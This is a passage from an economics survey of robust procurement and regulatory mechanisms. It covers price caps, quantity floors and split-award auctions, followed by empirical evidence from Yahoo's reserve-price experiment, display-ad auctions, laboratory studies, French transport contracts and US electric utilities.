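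The policy does fairly well in the earlier example of Baron and Myerson's model, where consumers buy 1 − p units and the firm's unit cost is uniform between 0 and 1. A cap of 1/2 gives consumers an average gain of 0.063, compared with 0.083 under the Bayesian optimum and 0.042 without regulation. A regulator who knew the cost distribution but could use only a price cap would set it at 1/3, and consumers would gain 0.074 on average.

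A weakness of the regret criterion is that it depends on the highest value the regulator considers possible. If the regulator in this example thought that values might reach 2, it would set the cap at 1. No firm would want to charge more than that, so the cap would not help consumers. Bergemann and colleagues criticize regret in general for giving most weight to cases with the largest possible surplus. They prefer a ratio, which counts losing half of a small surplus as just as bad as losing half of a large one. The choice depends on whether the regulator worries more about the share of surplus lost or the amount.

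### Combining the worst case with a best guess

Maximising the worst-case payoff itself is less helpful. If costs may be so high that trade offers almost no gains, no mechanism guarantees more than zero, so the criterion cannot be used to separate good mechanisms from bad ones. Even when the buyer can put a limit on costs, many mechanisms usually share the highest guarantee. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, choose among them using a best guess about the distribution. They imagine an expert who designs a contract and a cautious authority that must approve it. The authority accepts only mechanisms with the highest possible guarantee, and the expert picks the one among these with the highest expected payoff under the expert's own model.

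Suppose the buyer's demand is 10 − p and the supplier's unit cost, c, is between 2 and 4. The expert thinks all costs in this range are equally likely. The virtual cost is then 2c − 2, and Baron and Myerson's rule buys 12 − 2c units. This falls from 8 units at a cost of 2 to 4 units at a cost of 4. Buying less at high costs reduces the rents of lower-cost suppliers. But if the expert is wrong and the cost is always 4, there are no lower-cost suppliers, so the buyer gives up two worthwhile units without reducing any rents.

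Mishra and colleagues show that the best approved mechanism follows Baron and Myerson's rule but never buys less than the efficient quantity for the highest cost. In this example that minimum is 6 units, and it applies when the cost is above 3.

| Rule | Buyer's gain in the worst case | Expected gain if the expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson's rule | 16 | 18.67 |
| Always buy 6 units at 4 each | 18 | 18.00 |
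| Baron and Myerson's rule with a floor of 6 units | 18 | 18.33 |

The floor raises the guarantee by 2 and lowers the expected gain by only 0.33. Always buying 6 units gives the same guarantee but makes no use of what the expert knows. With the floor, the supplier with the highest possible cost delivers the efficient quantity, as the supplier with the lowest possible cost already did without it.

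A buyer who is uncertain about demand may overestimate the value of the good and buy too much, so it may have to buy less from suppliers with intermediate costs than Baron and Myerson's rule prescribes. If the supplier sells to the public, the regulator can instead fix the price and let the quantity adjust to demand. Fixing the price is always better when the regulator doesn't need approval. When approval is required, Mishra and colleagues find that fixing the quantity is better if the expert's preferred markups are large, and fixing the price is better if demand is very uncertain.

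These results depend on a firm upper limit on costs. If costs could reach 6 instead of 4, the floor would fall to 4 units and the highest possible guarantee would fall from 18 to 8.

### Splitting work among suppliers

A buyer may want several suppliers even when one is cheapest, because a sole supplier may fail, or raise its prices once its rivals have left the market. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) studies ways to divide a job while still favouring cheaper suppliers. The researchers are interested in blockchain protocols, which buy computing work, including running AI models, from anyone who offers it.

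The first mechanism gives each supplier a share of the work in proportion to its reported cost raised to the power −m. If two suppliers have unit costs of 1 and 2 and m is 2, the first gets 80% of the work and the second 20%. A higher m gives more of the work to the cheapest supplier, and an m near zero divides it almost equally. Since a supplier's share falls as its reported cost rises, Myerson's payment rule makes reporting its true cost a dominant strategy.

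Contracts are compared by social cost, the total cost of doing the work, relative to its minimum. In the example, splitting the job raises social cost from 1 to 1.2. With n suppliers and m of at least 1, social cost is at most 1 + (n/m)^(1/m) times the minimum. This bound is loose for small numbers. For two suppliers and m = 2 it equals 2, but the worst case is about 1.21, when one supplier costs 2.4 times as much as the other. A much more expensive supplier raises social cost less because it gets hardly any work.

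Social cost leaves out the suppliers' rents, which can be much larger. In the example, the buyer has to pay 3.88 in total to get both suppliers to bid honestly. That is 94% more than the 2 it would pay in an ordinary second-price auction, although the work costs 20% more to do. Without a limit on bids, payments have no upper limit either. If the buyer refused bids above 3, it would pay 2.38.

This mechanism also rewards a supplier for entering under several names, since each name earns a share of the work. Garimidi and colleagues propose a contest that avoids this. The buyer sets a budget, suppliers submit bids, and both the work and the budget are divided in proportion to the bids. Each supplier pays its bid, so it gains nothing by splitting that bid among several names. If the budget is γ times the lowest cost, social cost is at most (γ + 3)/4 times the minimum. With costs of 1 and 2 and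 a budget of 3, the cheaper supplier does two thirds of the work, social cost is 1.33, and the buyer pays 2.33 after deducting the bids. However, suppliers can lose money if they misjudge their rivals, and the analysis assumes that they know each other's costs.

In a third mechanism, the buyer divides the work as in the first but pays each supplier its own bid for its share. A supplier that bids at least its cost cannot lose money. In equilibrium, no supplier gets more than 1 − 1/m of the work, but suppliers can again gain by using several names.

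These ratios measure only the extra cost of the work, not the benefit of having more than one supplier. The buyer has to decide whether a more reliable supply is worth that cost and the higher payments.

### The guarantees side by side

The percentages in the table have different denominators, and three of the guarantees are amounts of money.

| Mechanism | What the principal knows | Yardstick | Guarantee | Conditions |
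|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price or reimbursement (Rogerson) | Distribution of innate costs, and effort costs | Optimal menu's saving over reimbursement | At least 75% | Uniform innate costs, quadratic effort costs |
| Cost sharing or reimbursement (Chu and Sappington) | Distribution of innate costs, and effort costs | Optimal menu's saving over reimbursement | More than 73% | Power distributions of innate costs, quadratic effort costs |
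| Fixed price or reimbursement (Garrett) | Distribution of innate costs, but not effort costs | Expected payment under the worst effort costs | The lowest that any menu can achieve | Buyer must have the work done and sees the bill |
| Constant share of the buyer's value (Bergemann and colleagues) | Its own demand | First best | 37% to 100% if unit cost is constant; 0 to 100% if it may rise | Constant elasticity of demand above 1 |
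| Price cap (Guo and Shmaya) | Highest possible consumer value | Regret, in money | At most half the highest value | Regulator puts no weight on profit |
| Baron and Myerson's rule with a quantity floor (Mishra and colleagues) | Range of costs, and a best guess at their distribution | Buyer's worst-case gain, then expected gain | The efficient surplus at the highest cost | Known demand, virtual cost that rises with cost |
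| Truthful split award (Garimidi and colleagues) | Nothing about costs | Lowest possible social cost | At most 1 + (n/m)^(1/m) times the minimum | Constant unit costs, m of at least 1; payments have no limit unless the buyer caps bids |

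## Evidence from auctions, laboratories and regulated utilities

Sellers usually set reserve prices below the optimum in Myerson's theory. Economists have estimated bidders' values in several markets, including timber and real estate auctions. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) reports that all of these studies found actual reserves well below the estimated optimum. Either the sellers were losing money, or the theory leaves out something that makes high reserves unprofitable, such as bidders staying away.

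Such estimates cannot show which explanation is right, because they use the theory to calculate what a higher reserve would earn. An experiment can measure that revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe two earlier experiments with collectibles. In one, David Reiley sold trading cards in first-price auctions and found that reserves led to fewer sales but higher bids, as the theory predicts. In the other, Jennifer Brown and John Morgan sold coins and found that a reserve of 70% of the dealer's price raised revenue, although fewer people bid.

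### Reserve prices at Yahoo

In 2008, Yahoo tested new reserve prices on 461,648 search keywords. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the highest bidder's ad gets the top position on the page, which attracts the most clicks. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below. Although bidding one's true value is generally not an equilibrium of this auction, Ostrovsky and Schwarz show that if advertisers' values come from the same regular distribution, the auction has an equilibrium that earns the maximum revenue when the reserve is the value at which the virtual valuation is zero.

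A reserve price raises revenue more when there are several positions to sell. Suppose two advertisers have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the second position gets 0.7 clicks for every click on the first. Without a reserve, each advertiser gets at least 0.7 clicks for free and competes only for the other 0.3, so Yahoo earns 0.1. With a reserve of 1/2, it earns 0.475. Even with six advertisers, the reserve raises revenue by 45%, compared with 0.3% when there is only one position.

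To estimate advertisers' values, Yahoo recorded the average number of bidders on each keyword, the average bid and the spread of bids over several weeks. It left out the highest bid in each auction because the top advertiser pays the next bid, so any higher bid would have had the same result. Yahoo assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. It then simulated auctions with different lognormal distributions and numbers of potential bidders, and chose the combination that best matched the three recorded figures. It had to estimate the number of potential bidders because its existing reserve of 10 cents kept out advertisers with lower values.

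The median estimate of the optimal reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of keywords had estimates of 72 cents or more. Yahoo adjusted these figures in two ways before using them:

- For most keywords, it moved the reserve only 40%, 50% or 60% of the way from 10 cents to the estimated optimum. In a simulation with six bidders and an optimal reserve of 37 cents, a reserve of 10 cents earns 86% of the maximum revenue and one halfway to the optimum earns 96%. Going too high by the same amount may cost much more, which Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest is one reason why sellers set low reserves.
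- It gave lower reserves to ads with higher quality scores, in line with its usual pricing. Myerson's formula does not call for this discount.

Yahoo randomly chose 5% of the keywords as a control group and kept their reserve at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June with 30 days in August, after the new reserves had taken full effect. The new reserves removed almost one ad per page on average. Revenue per keyword rose by 13% relative to the control group, but leaving out a single control keyword reduced the gain to about 8%. The number of searches changed greatly between the two periods, partly because of events such as Mother's Day and the Beijing Olympics. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz held the number of searches for each keyword constant, the gain was 2.7%.

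| Keywords | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Estimated optimal reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Estimated optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

These effects were measured rather than simulated. The last two rows support the theory's prediction that reserves help most when there are few bidders. The losses are harder to explain. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that when the optimal reserve was close to 10 cents, the quality discount left some advertisers with a lower reserve than before. On rarely searched keywords, advertisers may not have chosen their bids carefully, or Yahoo may have estimated their values badly.

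The experiment shows that moving towards the theoretical reserve raised revenue overall, but it does not show that the theoretical reserve is the best one. Yahoo did not test the full increase on most keywords, and Ostrovsky and Schwarz found no systematic difference between moving 40%, 50% and 60% of the way there.

One month of data is also weak evidence of how advertisers respond in the long run. If they realise that Yahoo uses their bids to set future reserves, they have a reason to bid less. Yahoo ignored this problem, partly because a single advertiser has little influence on the reserve when there are many bidders. But the reserves raised revenue most on keywords with few advertisers, where each one has more influence. Yahoo could have avoided the problem by basing each advertiser's reserve only on the other advertisers' bids, but it wanted the same reserve for everyone, apart from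 the quality adjustment. Advertisers might also move their spending to other search engines over time.

### Advertisers who need a minimum audience

Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, found a much larger effect at a big online publisher that had not been using reserve prices. The publisher sells each showing of an ad, called an impression, in a separate second-price auction. Choi and Mela matched 12 pairs of similar ad slots and randomly assigned a reserve to one slot in each pair. Over about six weeks, the reserves raised revenue by 32% per impression offered, compared with the control slots. A later article in *Marketing Science*, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a measured gain of 35% over a zero reserve.

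The gain at Yahoo was smaller partly because Yahoo already had a reserve. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's simulation of a keyword with two bidders and an optimal reserve of 37 cents, an auction with no reserve earns 24% of the maximum revenue, while one with a reserve of 10 cents earns 63%.

Choi and Mela also found that advertisers raised their bids by an average of 6 cents per thousand impressions when they faced a reserve. An honest bid in a second-price auction does not depend on the reserve, so bids should not have changed. Advertisers won about as many impressions as before and paid more in total. If they had been limited by their budgets, their bids and total spending would not both have risen. Choi and Mela concluded that some advertisers need to win a minimum number of impressions. The evidence on bids is limited to advertisers that shared their bids with the publisher and accounted for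 about 16% of revenue.

Such a requirement can raise the best reserve. Suppose an advertiser has no rivals, values impressions at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10, and must win at least half of them. If the reserve is 6, the advertiser wins only 40% by bidding its true values. It therefore adds 1 to every bid and also buys the impressions worth between 5 and 6, at a loss. Without the requirement, the publisher's best reserve would be 5, which earns 2.5 per impression offered. With the requirement, the publisher can charge 7.5, the average value of the better half of the impressions, and earn 3.75. At any higher price, the advertiser would do better to leave.

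This violates the assumption that a bidder's gain from an auction depends only on its value for that object and what it pays, because the benefit of winning one impression depends on how many others the advertiser wins. Honest bidding is no longer the best strategy in each auction, and bids may overstate values. The virtual valuation of a single impression therefore doesn't give the right reserve price, even if advertisers are risk neutral and their values are independent.

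Choi and Mela set the reserves in their experiment as if advertisers had no such requirement, and they estimate that this made the reserves 27% too low. According to their *Marketing Science* article, allowing for the requirement would raise revenue by another nine percentage points. Both figures come from a model of advertisers' behaviour. In a final field experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the reserves calculated from the model, which supports using it to set prices.

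### Reserve prices in the laboratory

In *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?* (2011), Andrew Davis, Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica had participants act as sellers in laboratory auctions with different numbers of bidders. A risk-neutral seller should choose the same reserve price however many bidders there are, but the participants tended to set higher reserves when there were more bidders.

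This habit can reduce revenue. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the best reserve is 50 however many bidders there are, but a seller sets 30 for two bidders and 70 for five. The seller earns 38.7 instead of 41.7 with two bidders, and 63.9 instead of 67.2 with five. With five bidders, even having no reserve would earn more, 66.7, because competition already keeps the price high. A reserve helps most when there are few bidders, which is when this seller sets it too low.

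### Do regulators already use the best contract?

Regulators rarely use the optimal menus that Laffont and Tirole proposed, so economists simulate the optimal contracts instead of comparing results before and after adoption. The simulations rely on estimates of firms' innate costs and of how firms respond to incentives. These are hard to estimate separately because a high bill may come from a high innate cost or from a lack of effort.

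One solution is to assume that the regulator already behaves optimally. *Contract Choice, Incentives, and Political Capture in the Public Sector* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2010) cites a 1994 study of Californian water regulation in which Frank Wolak assumed that the regulator used a mechanism like Baron and Myerson's. Under this assumption, an economist can infer the firm's private cost from the regulator's decisions. In the earlier example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, a regulator who cares only about consumers sets a price of twice the firm's unit cost, so a price of 0.8 implies a cost of 0.4. But if the regulator actually sets the price equal to the cost, the true cost is 0.8. This approach also cannot show how much a regulator would gain by adopting the optimal mechanism, because it assumes that the regulator already uses it.

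Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, avoided this assumption in a study of public transport in 59 French urban areas from 1985 to 1993. Each local authority either paid its operator a fixed price or reimbursed the operator's actual costs. If these contracts had come from an optimal menu, efficient operators would have chosen fixed prices and inefficient ones reimbursement. But Gagnepain and Ivaldi found no significant difference in innate efficiency between the two groups. They concluded that history and local politics had determined the contracts.

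They then simulated each authority switching to an optimal contract, once assuming that it knows only the range of its operator's possible efficiency levels and once assuming that it knows the exact level. In Bordeaux, which reimbursed costs, the switch would raise welfare by between 25 million and 33 million francs. In Lille, which paid a fixed price, the less informed authority would lose 11 million francs by switching, and the fully informed one would gain almost nothing. Gagnepain and Ivaldi infer that authorities using fixed prices already knew a good deal about their operators' costs.

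Their 2010 paper tested the assumption of optimal regulation directly, using data on 49 networks from 1987 to 2001. It compared a model in which authorities offer the optimal menu of contracts with one in which politically motivated authorities choose between the two simple contracts, and rejected the first. In the raw data, right-wing authorities used fixed prices in 64% of cases and left-wing authorities in 54%.

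Estimates of how much fixed prices reduce costs depend heavily on the model. In the 2002 study's raw data, average costs were 30% higher under fixed prices than under reimbursement. After adjusting for network size and other differences, Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated that costs were about 4% lower under fixed prices. In 2010, using a model that also explains why authorities chose each contract, they estimated a reduction of 12.1%. The two studies cover different years, but they argue that ignoring the choice of contract leads economists to underestimate the effect of incentives.

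### Better contracts for electric utilities

In *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation*, Abito (2019) used the timing of price reviews to separate utilities' innate costs from their effort. The data run from 1988 to 1999 and cover American electric utilities whose coal plants were subject to the first phase of a federal programme to reduce acid rain. State regulators set each utility's prices in a review called a rate case, which lasted just over a year on average. Prices then stayed roughly fixed until the next review, usually for a few years.

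A utility has little reason to save fuel during a rate case, because the regulator uses its costs to set the new prices. Once prices are fixed, the utility keeps whatever it saves. After adjusting for differences in output, fuel prices and other factors, Abito found that operating costs were 4% to 6% higher during rate cases than in the year after. Utilities also burned 4% to 6% more fuel for the same amount of electricity. These differences come from observed data and do not depend on Laffont and Tirole's model.

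To estimate the model, Abito assumed that utilities make no effort to cut costs during rate cases and make the efficient amount of effort between them. If a utility's costs are 100 during a rate case and 95 afterwards, with everything else equal, its innate cost is 100 and its effort saves 5. At the efficient amount, saving another dollar would take effort worth a dollar to the utility, so the size of the saving also shows how burdensome effort is.

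Utilities might instead ask for rate cases when their costs are temporarily high. Abito adjusted the estimates for this possibility and read summaries of about 50 rate cases. Most began for reasons related to the utility's investments, such as adding a new plant to its regulated assets. Abito argues that the true gain from better contracts is larger than the estimate if utilities make some effort during rate cases, or less than the efficient effort afterwards.

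Abito then simulated contracts, assuming that each ton of sulphur dioxide does $100 of damage and that raising a dollar of tax costs society an extra 30 cents. The optimal mechanism raised welfare by $686 million a year compared with full reimbursement, a gain equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices.

| Contract | Simulated annual gain over full reimbursement | Share of the optimal gain |
|---|---|---|
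| One fixed price for all utilities | $368 million | 54% |
| Choice of a fixed price or reimbursement | about $446 million | 65% |
| Laffont and Tirole's optimal mechanism | $686 million | 100% |

All the gains in the table are simulated, since none of these utilities faced the optimal mechanism. The comparison with full reimbursement also assumes that utilities make no effort to cut costs. In Abito's model, they do make an effort between rate cases, so the gain over the regulation they actually faced could be smaller.

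A single fixed price that even the least efficient utility can accept leaves large rents to the others. Abito estimated that innate costs varied widely, with a long tail of very inefficient utilities. Under the best two-contract menu, the least efficient quarter choose reimbursement and the rest accept a lower fixed price. The menu achieves at least 65% of the optimal gain when the extra cost of raising a dollar of tax is between zero and a dollar. Rogerson calculated 75% for uniformly distributed costs, but Abito's figure uses a distribution estimated from real firms and also counts the benefits of lower pollution.
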